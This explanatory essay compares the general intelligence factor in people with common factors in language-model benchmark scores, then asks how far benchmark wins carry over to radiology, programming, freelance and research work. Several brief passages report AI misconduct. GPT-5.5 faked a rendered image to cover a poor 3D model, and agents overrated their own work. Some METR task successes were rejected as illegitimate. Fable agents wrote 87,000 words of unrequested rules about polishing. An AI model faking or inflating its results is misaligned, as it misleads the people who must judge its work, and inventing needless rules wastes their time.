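If scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected score on a second test is the score on the first multiplied by the correlation between the tests, *r*. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) If *r* is 0.5, a woman two standard deviations above average in arithmetic should be about one above average in memory. The memory scores of people with her arithmetic score will vary around that prediction, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), or 0.87. She therefore has an 88 per cent chance of being above average in memory, but only a 12 per cent chance of being at least two standard deviations above it.

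Psychologists summarise many such correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. In people, the largest is a common factor that accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, the standard measure of how much scores differ. Spearman called it *g*, for general intelligence. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted average of the tests that captures as much variance as possible. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, its share is

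(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k*.

If twenty tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, their first principal component accounts for 52.5 per cent of the variance in standardised scores. With five such tests, it accounts for 60 per cent, although the tests are no more closely related. A large share is therefore weaker evidence that tests are closely related when there are only a few of them.

In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued for seven separate primary abilities, such as verbal fluency and perceptual speed, instead of one general one. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, describe how later researchers reconciled the two views by arranging abilities in a hierarchy. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, from which Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities. It has three levels:

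| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The general factor | *g* |
| Middle | About 16 broad abilities | Fluid reasoning, which means solving unfamiliar problems |
| Bottom | Many narrow abilities | Reasoning with quantities |

Another broad ability is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. Raymond Cattell separated it from fluid reasoning in 1943. As people age, fluid reasoning declines while knowledge grows. Tests of the same or similar broad abilities predict one another best. In a study of 6,701 schoolchildren, reading and writing ability correlated with specialised knowledge at 0.91.

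### Where the correlations come from

Spearman thought the common factor reflected a single capacity, a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In later versions of this idea, the capacity is the speed at which the brain processes information, or a particular network of brain regions.

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single capacity. If the mind contains thousands of small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random half of them, any two tests will share about half their processes, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a similar idea, process overlap theory, in 2016. In their theory, many different tests need the same few processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, so the overlap isn't random.

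Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested in 2006 that abilities support one another as a child develops. A child who reasons well gets more out of a book, and what she reads gives her more to reason with. Suppose each child has a natural level of reading, *R*, and of reasoning, *S*, and that these are unrelated and vary equally. If each ability also gains a quarter of the other's final level, the final levels are

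reading = *R* + ¼ × reasoning, and
reasoning = *S* + ¼ × reading.

Solving the two equations gives (16*R* + 4*S*) ÷ 15 for reading and (4*R* + 16*S*) ÷ 15 for reasoning. Each now depends on both *R* and *S*, so their correlation is 0.47, even though the natural levels were unrelated.

All three explanations can therefore produce correlations of about the size that psychologists observe. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the common factor as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from the common factor as a cause, which is only a theory. Someone who wants to predict a person's memory from her arithmetic can ignore the difference. It matters more when predicting a machine's abilities, because the machine may have none of the causes that link human abilities. A calculator's adding circuits play no part in understanding words, and it never went through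 a period of development in which one skill could have helped another.

### Why a calculator's score predicts almost nothing

Suppose 1,000 people apply for an office job, and 100 of them could learn nearly any task in the office. Sixty of those 100 pass an arithmetic test, and so do 90 of the other 900. An employer who picks at random from the 150 who passed has a 40 per cent chance of getting a broadly capable worker, compared with 10 per cent when picking from all 1,000 applicants.

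Now 1,000 pocket calculators apply as well. They all pass, and none of them can do anything else. The test and the pass mark haven't changed, but a pass now tells the employer almost nothing:

| Applicants | Broadly capable, of all applicants | Broadly capable, of those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 10% | 40% |
| 1,000 people and 1,000 calculators | 5% | 5.2% |
| 1,000 calculators | 0% | 0% |

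The first employer relied on both the test and a fact about people. Observers of Deep Blue made the same inference from its chess, but they relied on a fact about human chess players.

Deep Blue's high score at chess does not predict its scores on other tests, because engineers can raise one score without affecting any other. Hernández-Orallo (2016) argues in *AI Evaluation* that a specialised system's score mostly measures the researchers who designed it, so it was really Deep Blue's team, with the help of a powerful computer, that beat Kasparov. In *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?*, van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson (2021) call Deep Blue a "cognitive wheel", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a clever device that works in a way nature does not. A wheel's good performance on a road is no reason to think it can climb a tree.

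After IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a fairer test. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of IQ tests for the machine. At the easier of two levels, its developers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests, much as IBM had done for *Jeopardy!*. At the harder level, the machine could use only the programs it already had.

### Factor studies of language models

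Language models are less like calculators because the same training affects their performance on many tests. Several researchers have treated models like people taking a set of mental tests and looked for a common factor in their scores.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together accounted for 82 per cent of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). The sample was small for so many tasks, and their statistical model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups.

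Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, and a common factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance in scores.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models trained only to predict text, from 21 families that each had one design in several sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80 per cent of the variance in the models' scores on eight benchmarks, and the first three together explained about 97 per cent.

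In studies from 2026, one dimension dominates models' test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor underlies the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyses 4,395 freely available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning and language puzzles. Krakauer compiled published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks.

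| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | – | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | – | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | – | 90% |

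The methods differ, and Krakauer's figure is partly due to the small number of tests. Still, the correlations are clearly higher than in people. If scores followed a bell curve and the correlation were 0.73, a model two standard deviations above average on one test would have about a 98 per cent chance of being above average on another.

A high score here means one above the average of the other language models. Correlations between tests show how models compare with each other, not whether any of them does well. If every model scores zero on a test, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did at storing long-term memories, the scores don't vary and the test can't contribute to any factor. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should mean positive correlations across tasks and not human-level performance. By that definition, a population of very weak models could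 have artificial general intelligence without being generally capable.

### What the second factor captures

The studies disagree about what the second factor measures. Ruan and colleagues found that it separated mathematics and programming from the other benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities like those in the human hierarchy, but found only one in addition to the common factor. That group combined knowledge with reading and writing. They did not find a separate factor for fluid reasoning, though two of their three tests of it were mathematics tests.

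In Krakauer's data, the second component explains about 7 per cent of the variance. It separates competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions from school word problems and short programming exercises, two of the tests that Ruan and colleagues had counted as reasoning. The results are compatible because the second component depends on which tests are included. Ruan and colleagues had no harder mathematics, so the school problems were among the most demanding reasoning tasks in their set. The recurring distinction is roughly between knowing things and working them out, which resembles Cattell's distinction between knowledge and fluid reasoning.

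Krakauer also removed the first component from the five scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The negative average is mostly a product of the arithmetic, though Krakauer took the result as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general one. The first component was almost a plain average of the five scores, and subtracting an average from each of the scores that make it up leaves remainders that add up to zero. Five such remainders must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the tests measure. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science at 0.59, and school mathematics with programming at 0.53.

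Some kinds of training may improve one factor at the expense of another. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50).

### One number for each model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. It assigns each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is steeper when the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. The predicted score is

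1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. A computer adjusts all the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Suppose GPT-4o, with a capability score of 1.77, gets 20 per cent on a new benchmark, and GPT-5, with 2.65, gets 80 per cent. The benchmark's difficulty must then be 2.21, halfway between the two capability scores, and its slope about 3.15. At its high setting, o1-mini has a capability score of 2.16, so it should get about 46 per cent. If it got 90 per cent instead, it would have some strength that its capability score doesn't reflect.

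The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81 per cent of the variance on average. This figure is high partly because they had fitted the formula to those same results.

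A comparison with METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, is more informative. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to time horizon for about 60 per cent of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the others. Their capability score, which combines many benchmarks, accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The combined score was therefore a better guide to performance on longer tasks than a typical single benchmark.

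The largest prediction errors show that one number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, but several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies train for different things. A calculator would be a much more extreme case, because no single value of *C* could predict full marks in arithmetic and zero on everything else.

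### Similar tests and related models

The high correlations may reflect the tests as much as the models. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so the sets were practically the same test. They covered law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability. Long tests also raise correlations because luck evens out over many questions, and half of these tests had about 300 questions or more. The six shortest tests correlated at only 0.63 on average. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human IQ test, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so a narrow choice of tests doesn't seem to explain the whole difference between models and people.

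*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75 per cent figure as a limitation of current benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Benchmark designers prefer short questions that a computer can mark. A factor drawn from such questions may predict how a model performs on similar questions but not how it would run a project. In Krakauer's data, a programming test and a hard general-knowledge test correlated at only 0.04, although few models were tested on both.

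The models are not independent either. Nearly all have a similar design and were trained on much of the same web text, and many on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals. If an original was trained on a lot of history and little mathematics, its hundreds of copies will have similar strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac removed 85 per cent of their models to reduce this problem and got much the same results as with larger samples. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. Researchers have no population of language models to sample at random, as psychologists do with adults.

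### Do all the scores simply rise together?

Shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but the link almost disappears among ten-year-olds alone. Language models could show a similar effect, since each year's models are better than the last year's at nearly everything.

Krakauer checked this by subtracting the score that a model's release date would predict from its actual score on each benchmark. Release date explained 47 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. A model that scored higher than its release date predicted on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

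Kearns did something similar with size, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the human level. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, and supports this with a new statistical model that included size. One large factor had accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance, but the new model split it into three smaller ones of 41, 36 and 14 per cent. However, the new model also used a different scale for scores, which stretches differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns used that scale without including size, the factors came out at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the change of scale had split the factor and size had little to do with it. How dominant the common factor looks therefore depends partly on how much a gain from 95 to 99 per cent counts compared with one from 50 to 54.

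Size and computing power are still part of the explanation. Ruan and colleagues found that, within each family of models, the general score rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. This makes it less likely that the common factor is a single faculty inside the models, but the factor remains useful for prediction. If extra training improves nearly everything, a high score on one test is evidence of extra training, and so of higher scores on other tests.

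The common factor might also be weakening as companies specialise. Krakauer reports that on four benchmarks the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group contains only four models, and with four models and four tests, the first component would often explain more than 50 per cent of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, so the remaining differences between their scores on those tests are mostly noise.

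### Predicting scores in advance

The best test of a common factor is whether it predicts scores that nobody has seen, because a statistical summary of old scores will always fit those scores fairly well. Ruan and colleagues came closest to doing this. They fitted formulas to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the results of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks such as unscrambling words, where performance had seemed to jump without warning. They also used weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, taking a series of actions to complete a task. In May 2024 they published their formulas and promised to check them against future models. By September they had 20 new models to check, including the largest version of Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up well.

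That check did not test predictions on new tasks, because each formula had already used earlier models' scores on the same task. To test this, Kearns left out each of the 19 puzzle types in turn when estimating the models' abilities. Kearns then used the weakest 80 per cent of scores on the missing type to calibrate the prediction for the strongest 20 per cent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be luck. All the puzzles were short multiple-choice questions, so the missing type was never very unfamiliar.

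A stricter test would use a kind of task that did not exist when the researchers calculated the general scores. Before anyone ran the models on it, the researchers would publish the ranking predicted by the common factor, along with rival rankings based on release date, size and the most similar existing benchmark. The common factor's ranking would have to be more accurate than all the others. Predicting actual percentages would be harder because, in Epoch's formula, a new benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown until at least two models have taken it. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, for example, the general scores could have suggested which model would come first, but not that the winner would score 0.5 per cent.

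Even a successful prediction would not show that the common factor is a cause. Researchers can investigate that by improving one ability and checking whether the others improve too, which is much easier with a model than with a person. Huan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two copies of one model, which ended with similar scores in mathematics but very different scores in conversation and instruction-following.

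## How far do benchmark wins carry over to real work?

The studies of common factors measure whether a model that does well on some tests will do well on others. Employers need to know whether it can do a job, which is harder to infer from test scores. Radiology is a good first example because people have been predicting for a decade that machines will be able to do radiologists' work.

### Radiology

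In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because the networks would obviously do better within five years. The next year, a Stanford team compared its network, CheXNet, with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in the same 420 chest X-rays. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. But neither had the patient's history or a side view of the chest, which a radiologist would normally want.

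Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time on it. They spent much of the rest advising other doctors, supervising scans, carrying out procedures and teaching. If a machine took over all the reading and nothing else changed, about 64 radiologists could do the work of 100. Whether hospitals would then employ fewer of them depends on how many more scans doctors order.

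Demand for radiologists has held up so far. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015, even though regulators had cleared hundreds of AI programs for use in radiology. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

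AI can save radiologists work. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, published in 2025, software sorted mammograms by risk so that only the riskiest needed two human readers. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. But giving doctors an accurate program doesn't always improve their diagnoses. When Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed an AI's predictions to 180 radiologists, the radiologists' diagnoses did not improve on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. They gave its predictions too little weight.

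Demand for radiologists is weak evidence about what machines can't do, because law and insurance also protect the job. In most places a doctor must sign the report even if a program read the scan. The radiology programs were also narrow, and each typically looked for a few conditions. A current language model can also read the patient's history and draft the letter to the surgeon, so any case for expecting more from today's systems has to rest on tests of broader work.

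### Tasks of 27 hours

METR, whose results Toby Ord used to study failure rates, has kept updating its estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the best public models of November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

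METR had to write new, harder tasks to measure this. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours on its older set unreliable.

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, and a stricter standard shortens the time horizon a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's summary that the best public models of early 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success but only 1.5 hours at 80 per cent. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes as illegitimate.

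The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3.

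Forecasters have found such noisy figures hard to use. In January the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's figure for November was 27 hours, though on different tasks, so the January guess now looks quite good.

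### What METR's tasks leave out

METR doesn't take its graph to mean that models will soon replace a large share of office workers, but people who share it online often imply this, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, come with complete instructions, and can be scored by a program. The people who set the human times had about five years' experience on average but were new to the project, so an eight-hour task is what a new hire could do in eight hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

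Averages also hide uneven performance across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model a few times on a given task would therefore often not have been enough to get it done.

METR's latest tests include some work that calls for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but they were still much weaker there than in programming, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people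 METR had tested.

### Developers on their own code

METR has also tested whether AI helps people who know their project well. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

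The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. With AI, they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent. They spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking code that often didn't meet the project's standards. Much of what they knew about those standards was not written anywhere the model could read.

METR started a larger trial later that year and described the results in February 2026. Ten of the original programmers returned, and they now finished their work in about 18 per cent less time with AI. For 47 new recruits the saving was about 4 per cent. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no saving. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, and others held back the jobs they most wanted to use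 it for, so the trial missed the cases where AI was likely to help most. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

The 2025 result was sound for the programmers and tools studied, but it was a poor basis for predicting how AI would affect programming even a year later.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the design of two other tests, which cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks that experts wrote to resemble their own work, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds. In both, people judge whether the machine's work is at least as good as a professional's.

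| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240, from 23 freelance fields |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 48% | 2.5% |
| Later best score in 2026 | 74% (February) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

By the February score, a model had equalled or beaten professionals on about three-quarters of a broad sample of office tasks, while the best freelance agent still failed on five projects out of six. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the success rate on freelance projects doesn't fall as the time a person would need rises, so the projects' length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Current models can fail to transcribe music that a professional would transcribe quickly,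 yet they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The kind of work matters more. Freelance projects often require an agent to operate design software and judge by eye whether the result looks right, and visual perception remains one of language models' weaker abilities.

The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 6 to 38 out of 240 projects. Better models explain only part of the improvement. The first agents had an hour for each project, while later ones had up to 24 hours and more suitable software. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, the Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a separate agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other models, to allow for its higher price.

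People were still needed to judge whether projects were acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched human ones, but it then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake the picture that was supposed to show it. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and look around, a kind of task that agents are bad at.

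Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant context themselves. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. The next month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, and none met the standard for an employee.

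### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI is unusually well placed to see how its models do on real work because its researchers use them throughout the day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

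A November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents complete such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Differences between the tasks could explain this gap even if the model isn't weak. Someone watching a training run mostly looks for known signs of trouble in a stream of numbers. Serving code has to work with a lot of other software and stay fast under heavy use, and a change that looks right on its own can slow down something else.

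These rates are far lower than expected from METR's tests. By the curve Gus Hamilton fitted to METR's earlier data, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 83 per cent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent, which implies a horizon of about three hours. The agents may differ from the best model METR tested, but that could hardly explain a ninefold gap in horizon.

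In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from this gap that influential forecasts are badly off. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. The 80 per cent standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15 per cent of the jobs researchers hand over rest on a mistaken idea, a perfect agent would succeed 85 per cent of the time, and a very good one might fall below 80 per cent even on short jobs.

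Naam also says that in-house progress is much slower than forecast, but OpenAI's own table only partly supports that. The rise in success rates between March and October implies that the in-house horizon grew two- or threefold, depending on the shape of the curve. At METR's doubling time, it would have grown nearly fourfold over those seven months. Agents therefore seem to perform much worse on real research than on the tests, but the gap in their rate of improvement seems smaller. The in-house horizon could have grown faster than this estimate if researchers gave the agents harder jobs as the agents improved.

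### Mollick on Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release on 9 November. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as being "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. This standard excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs.

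Fable succeeded at varied tasks. Given a single request, it turned a small keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it that worked the first time, though Mollick could find no instructions for converting the keyboard. When asked to start a business that would make $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it.

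Mollick stopped the experiment before Fable could take money from customers, partly out of worry that they would get nothing good in return. Some of the systems the plan relied on did not exist yet, and Fable had not had to manage sales and marketing. Mollick suspected that a person could make a real attempt at the business by adding a few hours of work a week, but doubted that Fable could consistently run a business alone.

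Most of the failures were failures of taste. Mollick asked for an engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first attempt was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests. Its next was a children's game about ringing bells. When it explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings without checking what Auden had written about the poem. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it detected none of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure how much of this was due to a weakness in the model and how much to an unclear request.

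Fable also had trouble stopping when it had done enough. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句"打磨"，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on Mollick's tests, describes a team of Fable agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. Mollick told them to stop making new ones and polish those they had. Within days, the agents had created a bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules about polishing. A human manager would probably have questioned the need for these rules long before they reached that length.

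These are Mollick's impressions of a few projects he chose himself. But they are consistent with METR's results on judgement, and the weaknesses he describes differ in kind from those of earlier models. The gaps are harder to describe, Mollick writes, because they no longer consist of simple errors and invented facts, and they are harder to test for the same reason.

### Why tests flatter the machine

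A benchmark has to be cheap enough to run on every new model, so its designers prefer tasks that fit in one file and have answers a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work without easy checks may not have sped up as much. Benchmarks therefore over-represent the work that is easiest to train for, even when no test questions have leaked into the training data.

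Test tasks also come with part of the job already done. On GDPval, somebody has already decided that the client needs a quotation, found the price list and attached it. An employee might have to discover that the price list is out of date, ask a colleague for the new one, and remember that this client always wants delivery included. Brand and Burnham point out that the machine can't ask questions or get feedback partway through a task on any of these benchmarks. They expect machines that score highly to change people's jobs, with less work done by hand and more time spent planning, delegating and checking.

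Checking costs money, and a little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person can do a task for $60. An agent attempts it for $2, a person checks the result for $20, and a person redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* and the checker catches every failure, the average cost is

2 + 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*).

| Agent's success rate | Average cost |
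|---|---|
| 25% | $67 |
| 46% | $54 |
| 79% | $35 |
| 95% | $25 |

The dollar amounts are invented, but the first three success rates are OpenAI's. At a 25 per cent success rate, the agent makes the work more expensive. It starts to save money at about 37 per cent, and at 79 per cent it saves nearly half the cost.

An employer could skip the checking, but then rare errors dominate the cost. If a mistake that slips through costs $5,000, an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time costs $52 per task on average, $50 of it from the one failure in a hundred. At 99.9 per cent, the average falls to $7. A benchmark would show this as a gain of 0.9 points. (Long jobs have the further problem that errors compound from step to step.)

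Better tools may also create work instead of removing it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and such projects may be more ambitious, but the result fits what happened in radiology.

### Why the gap can close quickly

The same arithmetic explains why a model can seem useless for a job and then come into wide use for it within a year, even without a dramatic change in the model. An agent whose success rate rises from 25 to 46 per cent still fails more often than not, but it now saves money instead of wasting it.

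Sceptics have often mistaken current weaknesses for lasting ones. For a long time, chatbots could not count the *r*s in "strawberry", which many people took as proof that language models could not think. An interviewer for Sana Labs remarked to Mollick that models were winning gold at mathematics Olympiads before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT got the strawberry question right. The models received words as tokens rather than separate letters, so the mistake was better evidence of how they took in text than of how well they could reason.

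The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real remote work. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported its first results under the headline that agents fail at 97 per cent of such work, and compared the 2.5 per cent success rate with the excitement about AI. That rate was correct, but within a year the best rate was six times as high.

AI also improved quickly at Epoch AI's own work. When the researcher Anson Ho earlier tried to hand parts of the job to AI, it failed every task. Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, the leading models were earning about two-thirds of the marks on a larger set of Epoch's tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because a model can earn marks for work that Epoch wouldn't accept from an employee.

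Publishing a weakness also gives developers a specific problem to work on. If the cause is a missing tool or a short memory, they can often fix it in the harness without waiting for a new model, as happened with the games of ARC-AGI-3. If a program can check the answers, they can train a model on the task directly. Neither approach works for taste and judgement, which is a reason to expect slower progress there. Still, the Center for AI Safety found that newer models' animations were visibly smoother and better matched to the soundtrack, even though no program can check whether a client will like an animation.

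## Do today's systems count as generally intelligent?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that artificial general intelligence might have arrived or be close. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that machines met some older definitions of the term years ago but still fall short of others.

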